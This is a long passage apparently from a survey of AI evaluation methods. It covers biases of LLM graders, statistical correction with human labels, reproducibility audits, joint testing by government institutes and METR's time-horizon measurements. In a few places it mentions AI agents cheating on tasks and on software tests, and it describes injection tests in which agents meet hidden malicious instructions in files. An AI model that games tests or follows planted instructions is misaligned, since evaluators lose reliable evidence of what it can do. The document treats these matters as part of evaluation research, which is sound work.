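Telling a grader who wrote an answer can itself bias the score. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models grade selections instead of written text, which removed clues from writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the grader didn't know whose selection it was. But graders gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, even when the labels were false. Evaluators can prevent this bias by leaving out the labels.

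### Grading the same answer again

Grading the same saved answers several times isolates the variation that comes from the grader, which the 23 runs of LiveMCPBench could not do. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) graded each of 312 outputs three times, covering eight versions of each of 39 tables. All three scores matched for 69% of the outputs, but the largest difference was 25 points. For only 41% of the tables, the same version (or the same tied versions) scored highest in all three rounds. A grader can be fairly consistent on single outputs and still be poor at picking the best of several similar ones.

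Scores averaged over many answers vary less than individual scores. The German benchmark *MÖVE* had GPT-4o Mini grade 200 items per task ten times, and the 95% confidence intervals for the averages were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. Intervals this narrow are enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but they are about as wide as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking.

More repetitions don't correct a grader that is too strict or too lenient. Each of Sunkavalli's graders gave stable marks after one or two gradings, but the marks were still wrong in the same direction. The statistics that evaluators use to report a grader's reliability can also be misleading. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example in which a common reliability coefficient was 0.52, which looks poor, but a grader that made no errors would have received the same figure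 because the coefficient depended largely on the set of answers.

### Work the grader could not have produced

As models improve, evaluators will want to grade work that is better than the grader could produce. This can succeed if checking an answer is easier than finding one. For example, finding two factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but checking that 89 × 97 is right takes a single multiplication.

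Grading is also easier when the grader has the correct answer to compare with. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions using official answers, and agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time. Most of its errors came from being too strict. It rejected an answer that people accepted in 10.8% of all cases, and accepted one that people rejected in 0.9%.

Even a very small grader can do well when the better answer is obvious. On PandaLM, a set of general comparisons, Yang and colleagues' smallest Qwen3 model agreed with the human verdict 78% of the time, and a model 19 times larger agreed 77% of the time. On LLMBar, which contains misleading answers, the small model was right 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while the larger one was right 68% of the time and the best grader, GLM-5.1, 90%. A weak grader is therefore most likely to fail when a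 wrong answer is persuasive, and stronger models may well write more persuasive wrong answers.

Checking an answer isn't easier than producing one if the grader has to solve the problem itself to notice the error. Roytburg and colleagues tested this on a reading comprehension benchmark with known answers. In 2,341 cases where Llama 3.1 8B had answered wrongly, it compared a wrong answer with a correct one. On average, it gave its own wrong answer a 34% probability of being the better one, and other models' wrong answers about 41%. A good grader would give wrong answers a probability close to 0%, and one that guessed would average 50%. The graders in this study were mostly small or old, but the problem could recur with stronger graders on harder questions.

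Law exams are a harder test because an answer can be wrong because of what it leaves out. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on a Polish qualifying exam for public procurement judges. The models averaged 72% for factual correctness but less than 40% for legal reasoning, and a model grader's marks differed substantially from the human committee's. The comparison doesn't show whether the grader lacked legal ability or just applied different standards.

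Graders with different standards can give very different scores even when they notice the same mistake. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), one Thai bar exam answer received scores of 1, 7 and 8 from three human examiners and between 5.5 and 6 from three models. The examiner who gave it 1 and GPT-5.4 Pro, which gave it 5.5, both found that it didn't cite the decisive section of the law. They differed on how much this omission mattered, and using a more capable grader wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

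All these experiments rely on people who know the right answer. They provide no direct evidence about work that human experts can't check either.

### Program checks, panels and rubrics

Evaluators can avoid many of these biases by grading with a program wherever one can check the answer. A program can run code or count the words in a summary without a language model's bias toward its own writing. It can still test the wrong thing, as τ-bench did when it passed an agent that returned nothing.

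Using several graders helps less than one might expect because their errors usually aren't independent. If they were, a majority vote of three graders that are each right 80% of the time would be right about 90% of the time. When Yang and colleagues sampled several verdicts from the same small Qwen3 model on LLMBar, a single verdict was right 46.3% of the time, a majority of three 47.5% and a majority of five 48.2%. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

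An average over a panel can also hide an important disagreement between graders. Xu and colleagues trained seven models on either artificial counselling conversations, written by GPT-3.5, or summaries of real interviews. On active listening, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the artificial data for all seven models, while Gemini Pro always preferred the interviews. An evaluator using only one of these graders would have drawn a clear but questionable conclusion about which data to use.

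For comparisons, evaluators can present each pair in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie. This cancels a simple preference for the first position, but it doubles the number of judgments and discards information from every pair with conflicting verdicts. In *Judging the Judges*, swapping the order lowered accuracy on misleading answers by 6.5 to 11.1 points for three of the models.

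Detailed rubrics break a general judgement into smaller questions, but *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that they don't remove self-preference. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with detailed criteria, one Gemma model overestimated its own score by nearly 11 points. The bias was lower for criteria that are easier to verify, such as whether an answer followed an instruction. Sunkavalli found that grading each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the tendency for a general impression to influence every mark.

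### Correcting the average with human labels

If people mark a random sample of the answers, an evaluator can measure the grader's average error and subtract it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Prediction-powered inference goes a step further and uses the sample to correct the score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimator for answers that either pass or fail:

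θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) Σ(Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ)

p̂ is the share of a large set of answers that the grader passes, and m is the number of answers in a separate sample that people have also marked. For each answer in the sample, Ŷⱼ is the grader's mark and Yⱼ is the human mark, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The sum divided by m is the grader's average error on the sample. If the sample is random, this equals on average the grader's error on the large set, so subtracting it removes the bias.

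Suppose a grader passes 80% of 2,000 answers. On another 200 answers, the grader passes 160 and people pass 148. The grader passes 12 too many, or 6% of the 200, so the corrected pass rate for the 2,000 answers is 80% − 6% = 74%.

The uncertainty comes from both sets of answers:

SE² = p̂(1−p̂)/n + (d − b²)/m

Here n is the size of the large set, d is the share of the sample on which the grader and the people disagree, and b is the average error. Suppose the grader passed 16 answers that people failed, and failed 4 that people passed. Then d is 20/200, or 0.10, and b is 0.06. The standard error is √(0.00008 + 0.00048), or about 2.4 points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 69% to 79%.

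The 200 human marks alone would also give 74%, but with a standard error of 3.1 points. Evaluators would need about 340 human marks to match the precision of the combined method. The grader's uncorrected interval, from 78% to 82%, is much narrower but doesn't contain the corrected estimate.

The method helps only if the grader is reasonably accurate. If the grader disagreed with people on 30% of the sample instead of 10%, with the same average error, the standard error would be about 4 points, larger than if the grader were ignored. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) describes a refinement called PPI++, which gives the grader's contribution a weight estimated from the data. A weight of 0 uses only the human marks, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above.

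Very small samples of human marks remain a problem. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites research in which the method sometimes did worse on such samples than the human marks alone. Its own software requires at least 15 human marks, though that isn't a recommended size. Grading more answers by machine doesn't help much. In the example, grading an unlimited number would reduce the standard error only from 2.4 to 2.2 points.

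The correction applies to an average, so it doesn't identify which answers the grader marked wrongly. It also holds only for answers like those in the sample. Because graders may favour related models, evaluators comparing two models should have people mark a sample from each. They also need to measure the error again when the grader changes.

The formula treats human marks as the truth, although human evaluations are often hard to reproduce too. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two researchers agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons, and the team had already excluded a third for poor quality. If a stricter group in the worked example had passed 130 of the 200 answers instead of 148, the corrected score would have been 65% instead of 74%. The confidence interval doesn't account for this difference, because it assumes that each answer has one correct mark.

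*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) argues that some answers have no single correct mark, because the criteria are ambiguous or people have good reasons to disagree. Evaluators usually combine the human marks into one label per answer and choose the grader that matches those labels best. In the paper's experiments, this method could select a grader that performed up to 34% worse than one chosen by methods that allow for disagreement.

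## Audits, reproductions and joint tests by several laboratories

A team that wants to repeat someone else's evaluation has to work out the set-up from the published description. If the description leaves out the prompt or the token limit, the team has to guess.

### What papers disclose

In *ReproEvalCard*, Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) checked 55 papers from 2022 to 2025, mostly on systems with several stages, such as a search step followed by a written answer. They looked for eight things a second team would need, including the prompts, the grader's settings and the scoring procedure. Randomness controls, such as a fixed seed or a stated number of runs, were missing from 75% of the papers. Intermediate traces, the logs of what a system searched for and which tools it called, were missing from 61%, and grading prompts or criteria were missing from 37%.

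They then tried to reconstruct the set-ups of 20 of these papers from the text and appendices alone, and succeeded with two. This was a strict test because they ignored any code published separately. It also treated all gaps alike. A second team can often make up for a missing seed by running the evaluation several times and comparing averages, but it can't recover a missing prompt that way.

Two annotators labelled the 20 papers independently, and their agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The small sample adds more uncertainty than the labelling does. Even if the 55 papers were a random sample of the field, the 95% interval for the 75% figure would run from about 62% to 84%.

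In a smaller audit, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) scored the papers that introduced 12 well-known benchmarks. Each paper got 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five areas, depending on how much it disclosed. The researchers began the audit after finding two reports that gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model. The reports had used different scaffolds, and the official scaffold had since changed version. After an afternoon's reading, the researchers couldn't tell which report to cite.

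| What the paper should disclose | Eight agent benchmarks | Four static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, task set and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools and environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Inference settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

No agent benchmark got full marks for its scaffold and environment, partly because none gave a digest of the software environment, a code calculated from the environment's exact contents. Some gave only a tag, a label that its owner can later attach to different contents. A team that follows the same instructions a year later may download different software without noticing.

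One auditor did all the scoring in a single pass, and the scores are inconsistent. AgentBench got full marks for inference settings because its paper gives the temperature and implies one attempt per task. The SWE-bench paper also gives its sampling method and states that each task was attempted once, but it got only half marks because it doesn't name the inference engine. The AgentBench paper doesn't name one either. On cost, MBPP, a set of short programming problems, got full marks for reporting training compute, while SWE-bench got zero although its paper reports training compute for one model.

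A second auditor might have caught these inconsistencies, but correcting them wouldn't remove the gap between the two groups. Without cost and the area that applies only to agents, the averages are 0.48 for the agent benchmarks and 0.71 for the static ones. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the scaffold area pulls the agent average down, but the average is slightly lower without it, at 0.36. The audit covered only 12 papers, so the result describes these benchmarks and not the whole literature. It left out later papers that report results on the same benchmarks and may describe their scaffolds better.

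Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements. A low score means a reader can't check the work, but the experiment may still have been careful.

### A shared format for results

The missing details would be easier to spot if everyone recorded results in the same way. Batzner and colleagues built Every Eval Ever for this purpose. It combines a standard record format with a public database that covers 22,235 models, 2,273 benchmarks and 31 reporting formats.

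Each record has up to five parts:

1. The source says who ran the evaluation, and whether that was the model's developer or an outside party.
2. The model section gives the model's name and how the evaluator reached it, either through a company's servers or with a named inference engine.
3. The configuration lists settings such as temperature and the token limit.
4. The results give each score with its meaning. A score of 0.31 is good on a toxicity measure, where lower is better, but poor on most programming tests.
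5. An optional file holds the prompt, output and mark for every question, and the full list of tool calls for agents.

Programs convert the logs of HELM, Inspect and EleutherAI's harness into the database's format. Few fields are required, so the database can include old results that lack some information. The maintainers never edit or delete an accepted record. If a record contains an error, they add a corrected one and link the two. If two valid results conflict, as LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores did, the database keeps both, each labelled with the name of its harness.

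Most of the missing information is about settings. When each of the 31 formats counts equally, every record includes the model's name and 77% include the metric, but only 27% include the platform that ran the model and 23% include the temperature. When each individual result counts equally instead, the share that includes the platform is far smaller, probably because a few very large sources omit it.

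Complete records allow comparisons that a table of scores alone doesn't. On CocoaBench, a test of general digital agents, GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% with each of two scaffolds, but the whole evaluation cost $111 with one and $166 with the other. On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with Claude Code and 42.2% with a scaffold called CORE-Agent. The older Opus 4.1 did better with CORE-Agent, scoring 51.1%, compared with 42.2% with Claude Code.

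### Fourteen HELM benchmarks, run again

Batzner and colleagues also used the format to check whether published results could be repeated. They reran three open models with about 7 billion parameters each (Pythia, Vicuna and Falcon) on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the scores on each question with HELM's official records. They matched questions using a hash of the prompt and correct answer, so two questions matched only if both were identical.

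Batzner and colleagues could compare 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The other three all involved Entity Matching, a test of whether a model can tell if two product listings describe the same item. Both sides had 1,000 questions with the same numbering, but none of the questions were the same. HELM's program merges two tables of products and then draws rows with a fixed random seed. A newer version of pandas, a data library, puts the merged rows in a different order, so the same seed selects different products. They confirmed this by running HELM with the old and new versions of pandas. If they had matched the questions by number, they would have unknowingly compared answers to different questions.

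The largest disagreement among the 39 was for Pythia on a test of logical reasoning. Its answers in the official run were all empty and scored zero, while those in the new run contained text and sometimes earned points. HELM was set to cut off each answer at the first line break. In the official run, which went through the hosting company Together AI, every answer began with a line break, so HELM deleted the whole answer. The new run used Hugging Face's Transformers library and didn't have this problem.

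On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched for all three models. This benchmark uses a temperature of 1, so two runs should sometimes disagree. If a model has a probability p of scoring on a question, two independent runs give the same mark with probability

p² + (1−p)²

With p at 4% for every question, the runs would agree 92% of the time. If p differs between questions but has the same average, agreement rises by twice the variance of p, because runs tend to agree on very easy and very hard questions. An agreement of 92% is therefore no sign of a fault. (The comparison wasn't quite even, because the official records kept one answer per question and the new ones kept five.)

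A few smaller differences remained, mainly for Pythia, whose answers themselves had changed. Batzner and colleagues suspect the software that ran the model but couldn't rule out other causes, such as different numerical precision. Even when they found the cause of a difference, they often needed HELM's own logs and source code to do so. A shared record can show that two results differ, but it doesn't always hold enough detail to explain why.

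### Repeating published studies

The HELM comparison used open models and public test software, but many studies use commercial models and their researchers' own code. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) looked at 85 papers from ICSE 2024 and ASE 2024, two leading software engineering conferences, and tried to repeat those that used OpenAI's models.

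| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Ran experiments with language models | 85 |
| Used OpenAI's models | 69 |
| Seemed to offer complete, working code and data | 18 |
| Proved complete enough to run | 5 |
| Partly reproduced | 2 |
| Fully reproduced | 0 |

Most of the 85 papers were eliminated before anyone could test their results. Thirty-five provided no code or data, and another 15 provided too little to use. Eight didn't specify which model was tested. Attempts to reproduce the 18 promising papers mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as missing scripts and incompatible software versions. The only problem specific to commercial models was that OpenAI had withdrawn some of them, which affected at least four papers.

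Angermeir and colleagues didn't ask the original researchers for help, so they tested what an outsider could do with the published material. They repeated each of the five studies up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study. A result counted as reproduced if the original figure fell within the range that covered about 95% of the new runs.

| Task and measure | Original | Range of new runs |
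|---|---|---|
| Translating Python code, success rate | 79.9% | 45.6–55.3% |
| Summarizing Python code, quality score | 16.4 | 14.5–15.5 |
| Finding security flaws, precision | 75.2% | 53.1–81.5% |
| Parsing Mac log files, similarity score | 0.881 | 0.896–0.902 |

This criterion favours noisy results. Precision in the security study varied between 50% and 82% from run to run, so a wide range of original figures would have passed. The log parser hardly varied, and its original score failed by 0.015, a difference few users would care about. The size of the gaps is therefore more informative than the count of two partial successes and three failures.

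The new runs affected each study's conclusions differently. The code summary study had proposed a way to improve prompts. In the new runs, this method still did slightly better than the standard one for Java but worse for Python and PHP, so the results no longer support recommending it in general. In a study of regular expressions, which are text-matching patterns, only five of 26 figures fell within the range, but the main trends were the same. The code translation study's success rate fell by almost 30 points, but this result is harder to interpret because the original paper didn't say which version of GPT-4 it used, so the model may have been different.

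The ACM awards a "reusable" badge to papers whose code and data conference reviewers have judged complete and well documented. A year later, half of the badged papers that Angermeir and colleagues examined didn't meet those requirements. Most of the code and data hadn't changed since the conferences, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the original reviews had been too lenient or the software that the code relied on had changed.

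### Human evaluations

Researchers usually check model graders against human scores, so it matters whether those scores can be repeated. ReproNLP was a series of shared projects in which laboratories repeated published human evaluations of text-generating systems. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) report eight repetitions of six evaluations in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*. They use CV* to measure how far scores differ. CV* is the standard deviation of the scores as a percentage of their average, corrected for very small samples. They call values up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium, and anything higher poor.

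| What people judged | CV* | Pairs of systems in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| How informative a summary is | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Which paraphrase is closer in meaning (two repetitions) | 4.8 and 5.1 | 6 of 6 in both |
| How readable questions about children's stories are | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether a restyled sentence keeps its meaning | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
| Which summary is better overall (two repetitions) | 43.5 and 23.3 | 1 of 1 and 0 of 1 |
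| Whether a scientific definition contains errors | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

How closely a repetition matched the original scores didn't always predict whether it produced the same ranking. The new readers of the children's questions gave every system lower scores, with one falling from 4.71 to 3.85 out of 5, but the order stayed the same. In the comparison of overall summary quality, only the repetition with scores closer to the original reversed the order of the two systems. Their average ranks in that repetition were just 0.03 apart, so the reversal could easily be due to chance.

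For the scientific definitions, the difference between the systems disappeared with a new pair of evaluators. The original pair agreed that 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions contained errors, while the new pair found errors in 57%, 51% and 54%. Because each evaluation used only two people, one unusual evaluator could have caused the change.

Where the human results conflicted, Belz and colleagues had language models do the same task. The models' results agreed with the original evaluation of the definitions, and with both the original and the first repetition on overall summary quality. Their results for the restyled sentences were inconclusive. This is weak evidence about which human results are right, because model graders can share a bias with one group of people. Belz and colleagues also warn that disagreement between the models and a repetition doesn't mean the repetition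 was badly done.

They pooled 26 sets of evaluations from 2023 to 2025. Evaluations with seven or more people usually had a CV* below 23, although one with only three had a CV* of 2.8. The highest values, 85 and 150, came from two tasks that asked people to count things in a text. Comparing outputs gave somewhat more reproducible results than rating each one separately, with an average CV* of 16 against 23. These patterns may have other causes, because the evaluations differed in many ways.

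In 2023 the organizers tried to copy every detail of the original experiments. They later gave this up as unachievable, and also decided that a sound evaluation should be robust to small differences. When a description was unclear, they agreed on one solution and had both laboratories use it. All eight repetitions in 2025 came from partners in the organizers' research project, and nobody entered the track open to any published work. Belz and colleagues expect the 2025 edition to be the last.

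### Joint tests by government institutes

Laboratories can plan a test together instead of waiting for someone to repeat a published result. The international network of AI safety institutes, since renamed, ran three joint tests in 2024 and 2025.

*A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) describes the first joint test, which the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran in October and November 2024. All three tested the open model Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. They knew that strong models had probably saturated these tests, but they wanted to study the testing process rather than the model.

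| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 |

On GSM8K, all three gave the model eight worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight. Their scores still differed by 6.5 points. The institutes shared their code and logs, read the outputs together, and traced the difference to how the software extracted the final answer and how long the model's reasoning could be. After Singapore updated its result, the three scores were within 1.6 points of each other.

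Joint debugging like this is good for finding faults, but it makes the final agreement less convincing. Teams have more reason to look for errors when their scores are out of line, so errors behind scores that look right may go undiscovered. The institutes discussed registering their methods in advance, which would reduce this risk.

The three institutes deliberately used different prompting methods on SQuAD 2.0. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its prompt. The British and Singaporean teams gave basic instructions, and the Singaporean team added four examples. The 9.4-point gap between the American and British scores therefore reflects the combined effect of several choices. Evaluators may want to know either what a model does with a simple prompt or what it can do with a good one, so the gap isn't an error to correct. The institutes dealt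 with it partly by reporting a range of scores across prompting strategies.

Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, a version of MMLU in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. All the worked examples were in English, which may have contributed to the gap.

The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, with contributions from Australia and from government bodies from Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The exercise used a single model grader, and the network added a second in the next exercise to compare the two.

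### The third exercise: agents

The network turned to agents in its third exercise, reported in July 2025. *International joint testing exercise*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the aim as aligning the participants' approaches to testing agents. UK AISI led a part on cybersecurity, and Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

For the second part, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the organizers took most of their 158 tasks from existing benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud. Native speakers checked translations from English into eight other languages. Two models acted as agents, and human annotators and two other models judged everything the agents did, including their reasoning and tool calls.

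Some of the source benchmarks used a language model to generate each tool's response, so an agent could get a different response each time. The organizers wrote fixed tools by hand instead, which let them compare languages under the same conditions. The tools only simulated their effects, so no agent could send a real phishing email. This made the tests safer and easier to repeat, but less realistic.

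The scoring rules depended on the kind of task. If a user asked for something harmful, the agent passed by refusing. If a harmless request led the agent to a file with a hidden malicious instruction, it had to ignore the instruction without refusing the whole task. For vague requests, an agent could also fail because it was unable to use the tools, so the pass rate partly measured competence. The stated formula also counted tasks that could not be judged because of a technical fault, so an agent that crashed often would have looked less safe.

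The design also limits what the human marks can show about the model graders. The annotators could see the graders' verdicts while marking, which may have biased their marks towards those verdicts and made the graders look more accurate than they were. Seah and colleagues counted a disagreement only when one side marked a pass and the other a fail. If a grader marked a fraud as completed and a person marked it as only started, that counted as agreement.

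Nine members took part in the exercise, but Singapore ran the main tests on fraud and leaks, and France and South Korea added variations. Each participant analyzed the results for its own language. If an agent did worse in one language, the cause could have been the language, the translation or stricter annotators. To separate these causes, several groups would have had to mark the same outputs.

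The cybersecurity part came closer to comparing laboratories, because three members ran evaluations. One was the EU's AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The exercise's report separately analyses prompt variations and bugs in the agents' virtual machines.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

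In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

In OpenAI's tests for made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers. The comparison can therefore depend heavily on the scoring, since counting only false answers favours Claude and counting correct answers may favour OpenAI's models.

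The exercise gave each company an outside view of its models from tests it hadn't designed. But it wasn't a reproduction, because the two companies didn't run the same test on the same model and compare scores. Each company also knew its own models best and had developed its tests while working on them, which could have affected the comparison in either direction. To find out whether it did, both companies would need to run one shared set of tests on all the models.

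### How much laboratories differ

Other fields have a standard way to measure disagreement between laboratories. ISO 5725, an international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, has many laboratories follow the same written procedure on identical samples, each more than once. The results separate two kinds of variation. Repeatability variance (s_r²) is the variation between repeated results from one laboratory, and between-laboratory variance (s_L²) is the variation between the laboratories' true averages. Together they make up the reproducibility variance:

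s_R² = s_L² + s_r²

Suppose the standard deviation is 4 points between laboratories and 2 points within each one. The reproducibility standard deviation is then √(16 + 4), or about 4.5 points. The difference between two results has twice the variance of one result, so 95% of differences fall within 1.96 × √2 standard deviations, which the standard rounds to 2.8. Two laboratories that each run the test once could differ by up to about 12.5 points even if neither did anything unusual. For two runs in the same laboratory, the limit would be 5.6 points.

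If each laboratory averaged four runs, s_r² would fall from 4 to 1, but the limit would fall only from 12.5 to 11.5 points. A clearer procedure could lower the limit much more, to about 6.3 points for single runs if it reduced the standard deviation between laboratories from 4 points to 1.

The organizers estimate s_L by calculating the variance of the laboratories' averages and subtracting the part due to repeatability, which is s_r²/2 if each laboratory runs the test twice. In the example, the averages would have a variance of about 18, and subtracting 2 leaves 16, so s_L is about 4. Without repeated runs, the organizers can estimate only the total, s_R.

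Three laboratories are too few to estimate precisely how much results vary between laboratories. In the 2024 exercise, the first GSM8K results had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. If laboratories' results follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 1.8 to 21 points. After debugging, the standard deviation was 0.9 points, with an interval from about 0.5 to 5.5. The two intervals overlap, so these figures alone can't show that debugging would reduce disagreement among laboratories in general. The British and American institutes each published an error margin of about half a point, but these margins match the ordinary formula for uncertainty from the choice of questions. Both institutes used the same questions, so the margins don't help estimate how much laboratories disagree.

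None of the other exercises provides a better estimate of s_L. The cybersecurity tests involved three laboratories, and ReproNLP had at most three for any one evaluation, including the original. Angermeir and colleagues repeated their own runs many times, but could compare them with results from only one other laboratory, the original one, which may have used a different version of the model. In the OpenAI–Anthropic exercise, one laboratory ran each test. No AI evaluation appears to have had enough laboratories to estimate s_L with useful precision.

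Organizers of ISO 5725 studies commonly recruit 8 to 15 laboratories. With ten laboratories, the 95% interval for a standard deviation of 3.4 points would be about 2.3 to 6.2 points. UK AISI (2026) lists ten members in the institutes' network, so the network could provide ten laboratories if every member ran the same test at least twice and submitted its results before seeing any other member's.

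## Evaluators' records: test ceilings, budgets and costs

Laboratories can agree closely on a score and still learn little from it if the best models pass nearly every task. The best-documented case comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR measures each model by its time horizon, which is the human working time needed for tasks that the model should complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The horizons of the best models have grown exponentially since 2019. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe METR's work as a key source of guidance on how fast AI is advancing.

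### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours, and a program can check the result of each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has five main steps:

1. METR pays professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is √(2 × 8), or four hours. When METR has no reliable human times for a task, it usually relies on an expert's estimate.
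2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, up to a limit on tokens and time.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and check whether it had enough tokens.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which can be written as

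p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1, so the chance of success, p, is one half for any β. An 80% chance of success requires (t/h)^β to be one quarter, so the 80% time horizon is h / 4^(1/β).

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a slope (β) of about 0.6. On that curve, it has a 60% chance of completing a six-hour task and a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour one. Because the slope is so shallow, the 50% horizon is a poor guide to which tasks someone can safely delegate.

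The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not agents, which are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

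METR calculates bootstrap confidence intervals. It resamples groups of similar tasks, then the tasks within each group, then the attempts at each task, so the intervals reflect random variation in both the choice of tasks and the outcome of each attempt.

### When a model passes the longest tasks

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the extra tasks made estimates for strong models more precise. The upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times.

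The improvement lasted only weeks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the new suite as nearly saturated. Opus 4.6 came out that month with an estimate of 12 hours and a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, cites this interval in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* as a reason not to take the estimate literally.

The interval is wide because METR had few tasks near the point it was trying to estimate. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30. The shallow curve also magnifies any error. If the true chance of success on a 12-hour task were 60% instead of 50%, the odds would be 1.5 times as high, and with a β of 0.6 the horizon would grow by a factor of 1.5^(1/0.6), or almost two.

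A time horizon has no maximum, unlike an ordinary benchmark score, which can't exceed 100%. If a model passed every task in the suite, its success rate wouldn't fall as tasks got longer, and no finite horizon would fit the data. The upper limit of 66 hours for Opus 4.6 is more than twice the length of METR's longest task. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

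New tasks also changed the results of old models:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The horizons of weak models mostly fell and those of strong models rose, so progress looked faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time of horizons dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It also switched to different evaluation software, but found that this explained only a small part of the changes. It could not check the whole trend, because it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models. Companies had withdrawn some of the others.

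These revisions were small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate. METR first put Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under 2 hours to over 20. The new suite gave 5 hours 20 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file as read in October 2026, gives about 4.9 hours, with a much narrower interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

### METR's tests of its own assumptions

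The October figure for Opus 4.5 also reflects a correction. Until March 2026, METR's software penalized steep curves too strongly. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In a research note that month, METR then checked which other choices could affect the results.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of two in either direction |
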